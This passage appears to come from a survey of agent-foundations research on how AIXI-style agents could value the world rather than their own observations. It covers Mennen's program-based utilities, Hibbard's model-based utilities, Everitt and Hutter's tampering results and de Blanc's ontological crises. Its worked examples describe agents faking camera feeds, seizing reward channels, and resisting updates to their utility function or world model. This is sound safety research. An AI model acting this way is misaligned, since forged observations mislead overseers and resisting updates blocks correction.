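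Under either interpretation, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it presses a button. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later always gives a higher reward, but never pressing gives no reward.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the best and worst scores still possible must both converge to its final score. The button example violates this requirement because an agent that never presses the button ends with 0, although at every step it could still have obtained almost 1. Ordinary discounted rewards satisfy it. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights halve at each step, after ten steps the rest of the history can change the total by less than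 0.001.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a continuous utility function always has an optimal policy. With finitely many actions and percepts, continuity also implies that utility is bounded, so de Blanc's problem cannot arise. But continuity does not prevent delusion. The goal-seeker's utility function is continuous because each step of delay halves the value of reaching the goal, yet the agent's optimal policy can still be to use the delusion box.

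## Can utility be defined over the program that runs the world?

A history-based utility function needs its own way to infer what has happened in the world from actions and observations. But AIXI's formula already includes candidate descriptions of the world, the programs $q$ that it weights by length. In December 2012, Alex Mennen proposed applying the utility function to those programs. A program-based utility function $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ takes a candidate world program and the agent's actions, and scores what happens in that world when the agent takes those actions.

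In reply to Heinisch's history-based version of AIXI, Mennen expected the agent to exploit any flaw in the designers' description of tampering, so the description would have to be perfect.

### Moving the score inside the sum

For each possible future, AIXI's formula multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that would produce that future. Without the alternating maxima and sums in front, the product is

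$$[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where $q(a_1 \ldots a_m)$ stands for the percepts that $q$ prints in response to those actions. Putting $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ in place of the bracket would make no sense, because the bracket is outside the sum over programs, where $q$ does not refer to anything. But all the programs in the sum print the same percepts, so the total reward is the same for each of them. The bracket can therefore move inside the sum without changing the result, just as $3(x + y)$ equals $3x + 3y$:

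$$\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} [\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,]\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each term now belongs to a single program, so the bracket can give way to a score for that program's world. With rewards removed from the percepts, the whole formula becomes

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \;\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\; 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

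The agent still uses observations to discard programs and to choose its later actions, but it no longer scores them.

$U$ needs only a deterministic program and the agent's actions as inputs, because together they determine everything that happens, including what the agent observes. Mennen preferred programs to semimeasures over percepts for this reason. Running a program gives its complete state at every step, so $U$ could even count the zeros that a simulated machine writes on a part of its tape the agent never sees. A semimeasure may give only the probabilities of percepts.

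Mennen also assumed that $U$ is bounded, which avoids the infinite or undefined expected utilities that de Blanc had found.

### A diamond or a picture of one

Suppose the agent gets a utility of 1 if it makes a diamond and 0 otherwise. It has one action left, and it can either build or send a stored image of a diamond through its own camera feed. Only two programs fit its history: a 10-bit program in which building makes a diamond, and a 12-bit program in which building makes only a picture of a diamond. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-12}$, a ratio of four to one, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2.

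| Action | Camera shows | Utility in the 10-bit world | Utility in the 12-bit world | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | A diamond | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fake the feed | A diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which scores only observations, would be indifferent between the two actions. Mennen's agent builds.

Mennen's agent can also gain from accurate observations. Suppose it has two steps left but only enough carbon for one attempt. Suppose also that a third action, pressing, makes a diamond in the 12-bit world and nothing in the other. If the agent first inspects its workshop, and the camera shows something different in each world, it will know whether to build or press. Inspecting raises its expected utility from 0.8 to 1. Faking the feed during the inspection would hide the difference and lose that gain, so the agent has a reason to keep its camera working.

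In other cases, no observation could ever distinguish the two worlds. This makes no difference to AIXI, which treats programs that always print the same percepts as interchangeable. It matters a great deal to Mennen's agent, and the probabilities of the two worlds stay at 0.8 and 0.2 forever. These probabilities depend on the lengths of the programs, which depend on the choice of universal machine. On a machine that swapped the two lengths, building would be worth only 0.2, and the agent would prefer any action that guaranteed a utility of 0.5. Leike and Hutter had shown that a badly chosen machine can keep AIXI from collecting the evidence that would correct its prior, but in this case no such evidence exists.

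Seven years before Mennen's proposal, Nick Hay noted in his lecture slides *Optimal Agents* (2005) that an agent can test its predictions of the next percept at every step and learn from its errors, but generally cannot test its conclusions about the rest of the world this way. Rewards are an exception because the agent receives them directly.

### The agent that always waits

So far the agent has had a fixed number of steps. For longer lives, Hutter had AIXI look only a limited distance ahead. This does not suit a program-based utility function, because actions beyond that distance also affect the world and $U$ would never receive them. Mennen therefore let the agent consider infinite futures. There may then be no best policy, so the agent compares its actions by the supremum of the expected utilities it could still achieve, which is the lowest number that none of them exceeds.

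Mennen then showed how this rule can fail, in a case much like Wyeth and Hutter's button. A toy agent can do $a$ or $b$ at each step. Its utility is $1 - 1/n$ if it first does $b$ at step $n$, and 0 if it never does. Until the agent does $b$, the supremum after $a$ is always 1, because it can still do $b$ arbitrarily late, while doing $b$ now gives less than 1. An agent that follows the rule therefore does $a$ at every step and ends with 0.

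To prevent this, Mennen required $U$ to be continuous in the agent's actions. If infinite action sequences agree with a given sequence on longer and longer initial stretches, their utilities must converge to that sequence's utility. The toy agent's utility function violates this condition, because utility approaches 1 as the first $b$ comes later and later, but "$a$ forever" has utility 0.

Mennen proved that if $U$ is bounded and meets the condition for every program, some policy reaches the supremum and the agent follows such a policy. He first showed that the agent's policy is the limit of a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the supremum. Within any one program, continuity then makes the utilities of those policies converge to the utility of the agent's policy. Convergence may take much longer for some programs than for others, but the total weight of the slow ones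 shrinks towards zero, and because $U$ is bounded, so does their contribution to expected utility.

Designers who reject the condition could instead have the agent choose at the start a policy within a small margin of the supremum, and keep to it. With a margin of 0.01, the toy agent could do $b$ at step 101 and fall short of the supremum by slightly less than 0.01.

Keeping to a plan requires the agent to trust its future self. In a second toy case, Mennen gave "$a$ forever" a utility of 1 and added an action $c$, which gives a utility of −1,000 if it comes before the first $b$. This function also violates the continuity condition, yet an agent that always carries out its plans can safely do $a$ forever, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. AIXI's formula leaves out accidents, but suppose that each time the agent tries to do $a$, it has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $c$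 instead. By step 32, waiting one more step would add about 0.00095 to its expected utility, but the risk of doing $c$ would subtract about 0.001, so it should do $b$.

### Can this agent still tamper?

Mennen concluded that an agent with a program-based utility function was in no danger of wireheading. This is true in the diamond example, because $U$ depends on the diamond in the program, so a false image does not increase it. But defining utility over programs does not guarantee this. If designers defined $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ as the total reward that $q$ prints, the agent would be AIXI again, with the same incentive to seize its reward channel.

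In fact, if the agent's life is finite and $U$ is bounded, a history-based utility function can produce exactly the same choices. For each history $h = a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m$, take the average utility over the programs that fit it, weighted by length:

$$\bar{U}(h) = \frac{\sum_{q} U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

Both sums run over the programs with $q(a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 \ldots o_m$. Dewey's agent multiplies the utility of each history by the total weight of these programs. This weight is the denominator, so the two cancel and leave the inner sum of Mennen's formula. The two agents therefore give every action the same value. The translation also works in the other direction. A program and a sequence of actions determine the observations, so any score for a history is also a score for a program together with actions. Heinisch and Mennen worked out the averaged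 version in an online discussion, in which Mennen supplied the weights missing from Heinisch's first attempt.

In the diamond example, $\bar{U}$ gives 0.8 to the history "build, then see a diamond" and 0 to "fake the feed, then see a diamond". The observation is the same in both, so the difference in score comes entirely from the action.

Hay had used the same kind of average from the start. In Hay's framework, the designers choose a variable in the world, such as the temperature of a room over time, and assign a utility to each of its possible values. The agent then scores a complete history of its actions and observations by the variable's expected utility given that history. One of Hay's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent observes and controls only parts of the board, but its utility is the number of gliders (small patterns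 that travel across the grid) on the entire board over the whole run.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes Mennen's proposal as a special case of its framework of utilities over histories. But for infinite lives, the paper's continuity condition excludes some utility functions that Mennen's condition allows. Suppose $U$ is 1 if the world is one particular program that shows a dark screen forever, and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect this $U$, so it meets Mennen's condition. After averaging, a history that stays dark forever scores more than 0, while a history with a single flash of light scores 0, however late the flash comes. The best and worst scores still possible therefore never converge as a dark history gets longer, which violates the paper's continuity condition.

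Both kinds of function can express the same goals for a finite life, but Mennen's version makes those goals easier to specify. In the earlier thermometer example, designers who had not thought of lighters wrote a utility function that an agent could fool with one. With a program-based function, they would only have to define what counts as a warm room inside a program. Any program that correctly predicts how the thermometer responds to a flame already includes the flame's effect. As the agent learns which programs fit its observations, its estimate of whether the room is warm improves, even though $U$ stays the same.

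Heinisch objected that designers would still have to identify the programs and actions that involve a delusion box, so Mennen had only rephrased the problem. This objection is too strong, because a $U$ that correctly identifies warm rooms does not depend on the agent's observations and so does not have to identify delusion boxes. However, it must be able to identify a warm room in every program.

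Heinisch still came to favour Mennen's version because of computability. Even if a program can approximate $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ from below, the equivalent history-based function is in general only limit-computable, because calculating it requires dividing by a total weight that no program can compute. Designers might therefore be able to write down the program-based function but not its history-based equivalent.

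### Finding a diamond in arbitrary code

In the diamond example, each program's description included whether it contained a diamond. A real $U$ would have to compute this from the program's code. Heinisch had already admitted that just defining a utility function meant solving the "really hard question" of how to recognise and describe the patterns people value.

*Ontology identification* considers defining utility over a program the central difficulty in building a version of AIXI that maximises diamonds. It uses diamonds as the example because they are easy to define, as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The designers know what a program's output means because it has to match the signal from the agent's camera. They have no similar way to interpret the rest of the program, and the article argues that no general rule can translate an arbitrary program into a statement about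 diamonds or carbon atoms.

The programs share no ontology, or common set of objects, states and variables. One might store a list of atoms, and another the field strengths at each point in space. A third might compute only what the camera is about to see, as many video games do, and keep no record of what lies behind a closed door. A diamond counter written for the first program would be useless for the second, and in the third there may be no fact about how many diamonds are behind the door.

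*Ontology identification* gives the extreme case of a program that could predict the camera signal by simulating a large universe, finding a superintelligent civilisation there and giving it a motive to make the predictions. To count the diamonds in the agent's own world, $U$ would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilisation and find the concept of a diamond in its thoughts. Even then, $U$ could obtain the count only if the civilisation had already calculated it.

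The agent can still tamper with its observations if $U$ interprets programs incorrectly. Suppose $U$ counts the image stored in the camera as a diamond, in both the 10-bit and the 12-bit program. Faking the feed now scores 1 and building still scores 0.8, so the agent fakes the feed. It does so because its utility function counts the wrong thing as a diamond, not because it values observations for their own sake.

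The objection does not refute Mennen's formula as mathematics. $U$ assigns a score to every program, so it covers every computable ontology in advance, and no discovery about physics could leave the agent without a goal. *Ontology identification* therefore goes too far in concluding that AIXI can be made to maximise only functions of its sensory input. But nobody has a method for constructing a suitable $U$, even for diamonds. The article suggests allowing only models in a language the designers can read, but they would have to choose that language before the agent has learned about the world.

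*Learning What to Value* does not prove that AIXI's programs vary too freely in their ontology for AIXI to easily have a utility function over its environment, although forum discussions sometimes credit Dewey with showing this. The paper first proposes utility functions over histories. Because writing out a suitable function by hand seemed impractical, it then turns to value learners, which are uncertain about the right utility function and treat their history as evidence about it. The concern about writing the function by hand comes from how complicated human goals are, whereas the objection from ontology applies even to a goal as simple as making diamonds.

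Even with a perfect $U$, Mennen's agent, like AIXI, would be outside the world it values. If an anvil crushes the agent's computer, $U$ will still include diamonds from later actions that the agent can no longer take, except in programs where crushing the computer also stops those actions from having any effect.

As with AIXI, the true world may be missing from the agent's hypotheses. The agent can then only apply $U$ to approximations of that world, unless someone finds a way for AIXI to model itself. The agent keeps the approximations that correctly predict its observations, but these may not contain the right number of diamonds. Two programs might predict the camera's input equally well while one contains a million diamonds and the other none.

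## What if the designers know what kinds of things the world contains?

Mennen's utility function must identify diamonds in every program that might be running the world. The task is easier for Hibbard's 2012 model-based utility functions because the agent first settles on a single model of the world. The designers describe something they expect the model to contain, such as a particular person, and the utility function scores that person's state in the model.

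Hibbard got the idea from his own habits of thought. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight. He could not hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he judged them reasonably happy. He based this judgement on his mental model of the house rather than on anything he could see. Watching a film changes what he sees, but he knows films are make-believe, so it does not change his opinion of the dogs.

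### From a history to a score

The candidate models are stochastic programs, which can make random choices as they run. One such program can describe a noisy world that AIXI would have to represent as a weighted mixture of deterministic programs. After a history $h$, the agent picks the most probable model:

$$\lambda(h) := \arg\max_{q}\, P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$ in response to the actions in $h$, and $\rho(q)$ is the program's prior weight, $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is its length. For example, a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin gives them 0.125, so if it were even one bit shorter, its product $P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$ would be larger.

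The chosen model, $q_0$, has internal states that the agent does not observe. Let $z$ be a possible history of those states. The utility function scores $h$ and $z$ together, and the agent averages the scores over all the hidden histories that might lie behind what it has seen:

$$u(h) := \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

In Hibbard's example, the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If the model gives a probability of 0.7 that he is healthy, given everything the agent has done and observed, the history scores 0.7.

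The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so they cannot refer to a variable by its name in the model. Instead, they write a specification, which for John Smith might contain a name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings. The agent first learns a model under a separate training utility function, then matches the specification to a structure in that model.

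How well this works depends on what the designers know. If they know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model in advance and define utility directly over the board. If they know some of what it contains but not how it all works, they can write specifications, and Hibbard puts the physical world in this category. If they know nothing, a model-based utility function is impossible, but Hibbard argues that the alternatives are then little better. A reward signal that accurately reflects what the agent should be doing already counts as substantial knowledge about the environment, and designers can't choose a good function of observations without knowing what the observations mean.

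### Three variables and a blindfold

Hibbard's main example is a tiny world with three Boolean variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1. They change at every step by these rules:

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \text{ with probability } 0.99, \text{ otherwise the opposite value}$$

$$r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Unless an error occurs or all three variables are 0, the world repeats a cycle of seven steps:

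| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (visible) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $r$ (hidden) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $v$ (visible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has two sensors, which normally show $s$ and $v$, and four switches, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. When it turns on $b$, the sensors show the settings of $c$ and $d$ instead, so these three switches make up a delusion box. The agent uses the remaining switch, $a$, to guess the value of "the environment variable that is not observed". Its utility is 1 at each step where $a$ equals that variable, and 0 otherwise.

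During training, the agent can work out that a third variable exists. The visible pair 1, 1 leads to 1, 0 after step 3 but to 0, 1 after step 5, so the current pair does not determine the next one. When the agent overwrites its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so something other than the sensors must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard wrote a program to try 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle. Coincidences among the random errors could still mislead the agent, so he concludes only that it will very probably learn the right model. If it does, the specification matches $r$.

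Hibbard proves that this agent never turns on $b$. The score of a history is

$$u(h) = P(r_t = 1 \mid h)\,[a_t = 1] + P(r_t = 0 \mid h)\,[a_t = 0]$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. If the agent has no idea what $r$ is, both probabilities are 0.5 and either guess scores 0.5. To score more, it has to push one of the probabilities towards 1, and for that it needs its sensors.

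Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it blinds itself. The first figure is slightly too low for these rules. Since $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, which the agent has just seen, an agent that keeps watching guesses right every time. If it blinds itself for one step, it has to work out the missing value of $s$ from earlier ones, and it will be wrong if an error occurred, which has a 1% chance. Over a longer blind period the errors accumulate, and the chance of a correct guess is

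$$\frac{1 + 0.98^{\,n}}{2}$$

where $n$ is the number of unseen steps at which an error would flip the current value. That is four in every seven. The agent's accuracy therefore falls to about 96% after seven blind steps, 72% after 70 and 51% after 350.

In Hibbard's second example, the utility function refers to a variable that the sensor does show. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new random value, and the agent has to predict it one step ahead. The agent can be certain on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. It would average 0.5 if it couldn't observe the variable. If the utility function referred to the sensor reading instead of the variable, the agent could make the sensor show whatever it had predicted and score 1 at every step.

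### How far the examples reach

Both examples reward a correct guess about something the agent cannot influence, so only information can help the agent. Most goals are different. For an agent that looks after John Smith, reading a thermometer adds to the expected utility only if the reading could change which treatment is best.

Hibbard concedes that once an agent has accurately learned a deterministic world, its utility function gives no extra value to further observation, because the agent can predict everything without looking. In the first example, if the chance of an error were zero, an agent that knew its position in the cycle could turn on $b$ forever and still guess right every time. He answers that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent could learn to predict it perfectly.

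Even in the deterministic case, however, the agent gains nothing by forging its observations. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate this point from the value of information. They divide the state of the world into an inner state $x$, which includes everything the designers care about, and a delusion function, which describes how the agent has altered its incoming signal. A utility function is "inner state based" if changing the delusion function never changes the utility. An agent with such a function values an action $a$ at

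$$\sum_{x} P(x \mid a)\, u(x)$$

where $P(x \mid a)$ is the probability it gives to the inner state $x$ after that action. The delusion function has dropped out, so the agent has no incentive to change it. The proof takes one line, since a sum over all delusions of something that doesn't depend on them leaves only the inner states.

The theorem covers an agent that takes a single action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would choose to keep observing its environment. Hibbard's first utility function, which depends only on $r$ and the guess, avoids the incentive to delude for the same reason. The later steps then make the agent worse off if it can't observe its environment.

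Everitt and Hutter also show why the condition is necessary. If designers define utility as the reward output by the delusion function, the agent prefers states in which its reward sensor is stuck at the maximum. A utility function that depends only slightly on the delusion is less dangerous. If altering the signal can never change the utility by more than 0.01, the agent will never give up more than 0.01 of expected utility from the inner state to alter it.

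In a footnote, Everitt and Hutter say Hibbard told them privately that he considered his model-based utility functions different in spirit from theirs. They respond that a similar argument seems to apply to both. The footnote does not give Hibbard's reasons, but one difference is that the theorem starts with a state already divided into inner state and delusion, whereas Hibbard's designers have only a description of something. The agent must find that thing in a model that does not exist when the designers write the description.

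### When the description fits nothing, or too much

Hibbard acknowledges that this search can fail. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent may not work, or it may keep learning in case it finds a match later. The specification may also match several things. He expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that avoid both problems, and he assumes that some algorithm will do the matching.

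In the toy example, the description can easily go wrong. Suppose the designers add a third sensor that shows $r$. The variable is the same and the agent now knows it better, but the description "the environment variable that is not observed" no longer matches anything. Or suppose the world contains a second hidden variable that rarely affects the sensors. Two variables now fit the description, and an agent that picks the wrong one will competently pursue the wrong goal. Similarly, a photograph of John Smith may match the man, his brother or an image of him on a hospital screen. If the agent settles on the image, it can keep "John Smith" healthy by editing the screen, even if its sensors work perfectly.

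The matching is easy in Hibbard's examples because the models consist of a few short logical rules with separate variables. Everitt and Hutter point out that designers may find it very hard to write a utility function over internal states they cannot interpret, such as those of a neural network.

The model may also omit things that the utility function depends on. As with Mennen's agent, accurate predictions of observations do not guarantee accurate utilities. One reader made this point in a comment on *Save the princess*, Heinisch's February 2013 post. Hibbard's agent models $r$ because $r$ becomes the visible $v$ one step later. If $r$ had no effect on anything visible, the shortest model would omit it. Similarly, the model can be relied on to include John Smith's health only if his health affects what the agent could observe.

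An inaccurate model can cause problems other than self-delusion. Hibbard remarks that an agent mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

### Which model scores the future?

To choose an action, the agent must score possible future histories. Hibbard's 2012 formulas leave it unclear which model the agent should use for this. Because $\lambda(h)$ depends on the history, they can be read as having the agent score each imagined future with the model it would infer in that future. In the worked example, however, the model stays fixed once training ends.

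The choice matters because, under the first reading, the agent can gain by arranging to believe something pleasant. Suppose two models remain. John Smith is ill in model A, which has probability 0.6, and healthy in model B, which has probability 0.4. The agent can either give him a treatment that cures 40% of ill people and does healthy people no harm, or run a poor test that clears every healthy person but also half of those who are ill.

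The agent accepts model A, so it expects a 50% chance that the test will clear him. A clear result would cut A's weight to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, below B's 0.4. The agent would then switch to B, in which he is healthy, and give that future a score of 1. The test therefore has a value of 0.5 and the treatment only 0.4, so the agent runs the test and leaves him ill. A perfect test would have no value, because under model A it would never clear him.

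This loophole comes from discarding every model but the most probable one, and it disappears if the agent keeps both models with their probabilities. The poor test would then clear John Smith 70% of the time, raising the probability that he is healthy to 57%, and would lower that probability to zero the rest of the time. On average, the probability would stay at 40%, whereas the treatment raises it to 64%.

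In his 2015 book, Hibbard closes it by scoring every imagined future with the model inferred from the present history $h_m$. His utility function, $u(h_m, h)$, takes both the history that supplies the model, $h_m$, and the history to be scored, $h$. In the example, the agent scores every future with model A, so the test is worth 0 and the agent gives the treatment.

The drawback of holding the model fixed is that the agent plans as if its present model were certainly true. In the diamond example, Mennen's agent inspected its workshop to find out which of two worlds it was in. Hibbard's agent would assume it was in the more probable world and see no point in inspecting anything, so it needs a separate reason to test its model. In his 2012 paper, Hibbard suggests that the agent should sometimes return to its training utility function, perhaps whenever its predictions become less accurate.

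When the agent updates its model, its utility function changes too, because the specification now refers to a structure in a different model. Hibbard notes that the agent may try to remove these updates from its own design, because its current, approximate utility function may assign higher utility to a future in which it keeps that function than to one in which it has a more accurate replacement. His proof that an agent would not choose to rewrite its utility function does not cover these updates, because they are part of the agent's definition and not something it chooses. As a partial remedy, he proposes that a separate system that only observes should learn a model first. The designers could then decide how much data and computing power to give that system before an acting agent uses the model.

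Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the conflict more generally because, in their view, Hibbard had shown only in specific cases how his proposal works. In their version, which they call belief-based rewards, the reward function takes as its input the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to make predictions. Suppose one predictive model encodes 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Unless someone adjusts the reward function, it will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

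An agent that takes such changes into account when it plans may therefore try to preserve its old predictive model. An agent that plans as if it will use its present model to choose all its later actions has no reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues show this assuming that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second design removes the incentive to forge observations, provided that the reward function interprets belief states correctly. If it interprets some of them incorrectly, the agent may be able to earn reward by getting into those states.

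A utility function that depends on people's opinions raises the same question about time. If John Smith's own verdict on his life determines the utility, the agent can increase the utility by altering John Smith. Hibbard would have the agent show the predicted future to a model of John Smith as he is today and use the model's verdict, which would not change if the agent altered the real John Smith. But Hibbard also thinks it would be catastrophic for machines to keep serving our old values after we had changed, so he wants the agent to consult people again at regular intervals. As with updates to the world model, the agent would have to make these updates whether or not its current utility function favoured them.

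### What an agent's utility can be about

These cases show that "utility over the agent's model" can mean two things. The agent may score the world that its present model predicts, or it may score the beliefs it expects to have. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Hubinger and Xu make this difference explicit by classifying utility functions according to which of four things they score.

| Utility is about | Example | A shortcut by the designers' standards |
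|---|---|---|
| States of the environment | A machine that maximises paperclips | None as long as it identifies paperclips correctly |
| Observations | A game-playing agent that values seeing a high score | Build a virtual reality |
| The agent's internal states | A machine that cares only about being happy | Alter its own internals |
| Actions | A machine that only wants to twitch | None, since twitching is the goal |

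AIXI belongs in the second row because its reward is part of its percept. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker belongs there too. Hibbard's agent belongs in the first row if it scores predicted states with its present model. If it scores the future with whatever model it will believe then, it moves towards the third row, and it alters its own internals through the poor medical test.

Hubinger and Xu conclude that "wireheading" is a confused concept. An agent that values observations is maximising its utility when it builds a virtual reality, and it might not understand why other agents don't do the same. On this view, the designers made the mistake when they chose what to define the utility function over.

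A utility function can also combine types, as Dewey's does by scoring observations and actions together. Some agents don't fit the table. A structural agent, as Hubinger and Xu call it, values a relation, such as the rule that turns its own internal states into actions. One version would adopt whichever rule a human overseer most approves of, instead of choosing each action for the approval it will bring. It would have no direct incentive to manipulate the overseer, though it might adopt a rule that only looks safe. A conditional agent first determines which utility function to maximise, for example from its observations of a person. A simple value learner works this way.

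Designers usually cannot tell these types apart by watching an agent. Hubinger and Xu imagine Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. A utility function over observations could produce the same refusal if it gave the sight of the entrance a very low score. This explanation is more complicated, but it fits everything Alice does. If an agent values observations but has not discovered that it can fool its sensors, it will also act just like one that values the world. Rewarding good behaviour therefore does not determine which type training will produce, and Hubinger and Xu suggest that designers would need tools for looking inside the agent.

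The classification assumes Cartesian separation, which no physical agent has. Hubinger and Xu don't expect an agent that discovers this to stop functioning, because people kept acting after learning that they were made of atoms. But its goals might shift. If it came to regard itself as the whole universe, a utility function over its internal states would become one over the environment.

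## What happens to the utility function when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Hibbard's agent searches each new model for something that fits its designers' description. But a new model may contain nothing of the kind the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's utility function is defined over the states or objects in its old ontology, so once the agent adopts a more accurate ontology, it can no longer work out the utility of anything.

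His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly separate objects, and its new model may not include atoms at all. The utility function would then have no input, even though the agent may predict its thermometer readings better than before.

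A goal defined on percepts avoids the crisis. No matter how the agent revises its theory of the world, its camera still delivers the same kinds of images and its reward channel the same kinds of numbers, so AIXI could move from classical to quantum physics without changing its goal. De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate whatever sends it.

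He wants programmers to write a utility function for one ontology that they understand, and a rule that automatically translates it into others. Ideally, before anyone switched the agent on, the rule would already cover every ontology the agent might adopt. Mennen's agent needs a score for every program that might be running the world, and such a rule could in principle supply those scores from a single hand-written function.

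### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Another matrix, $A$, holds the probability of each reading from the agent's sensors in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation is a stochastic map $\phi$, which assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the expected utility under that distribution. A second map goes from the old model to the new. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be an exact inverse.

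Good maps let each model do the other's predicting. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc measures the gap between two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

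$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P$ is the distribution to match and $Q$ the approximation. It is 0 when the two are identical. If $P$ is certain of an outcome to which $Q$ gives a probability of 1/2, the divergence is 1 bit. If $Q$ gives it 1/4, the divergence is 2 bits, and if $Q$ rules it out, the divergence is infinite. The best maps are those that minimise

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

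with the divergence of two matrices being the sum over their columns. (The paper's printed formula has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, where the dimensions do not match. The terms here follow its text.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end, or just possibly to the fourth cell from the left, where it had believed the right end was.

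De Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. Different runs got stuck at different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this map:

| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The goal carries over, because only the new right end maps to the old right end. If the goal had been to stand in the old third cell, the new fourth cell would score 1 and the new middle cell about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth.

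De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true for the two ends, and the old middle cells return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle cell returns to itself only 28% of the time. The loss is harmless in this example only because every cell it affects has a utility of 0.

The sensors also make the corridor an easy case. Only one old state produces the "right end" reading, so the sensor terms alone favor mapping the new right end to the old one. The translation could go wrong if the new model included a state with no counterpart in the old one. Suppose the agent learns that it can hold a photograph of the right end in front of its camera. That state also produces the "right end" reading, and the total is infinite unless $\phi$ gives the state some probability of being the old right end. The photograph state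 therefore inherits part of the goal's utility. The size of that part depends on the transitions, but a translation based on matching predictions can bring back the incentive that de Blanc wanted to remove.

He describes the method as ad hoc, limited to one class of models and too slow for large ones. It does not cover agents whose sensors or motors change, models with different time steps, or continuous models. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

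### Finding carbon in a model nobody wrote

In the corridor example, somebody wrote both models by hand. The problem is harder when the agent learns its model. Yudkowsky (2015) gives an example in *Diamond maximizer*, where the task is to make AIXI maximise diamonds. The programmers can define a diamond by its carbon bonds, but AIXI's programs have no common way of representing carbon that the programmers could look for. Soares (2015) calls this the ontology identification problem in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*.

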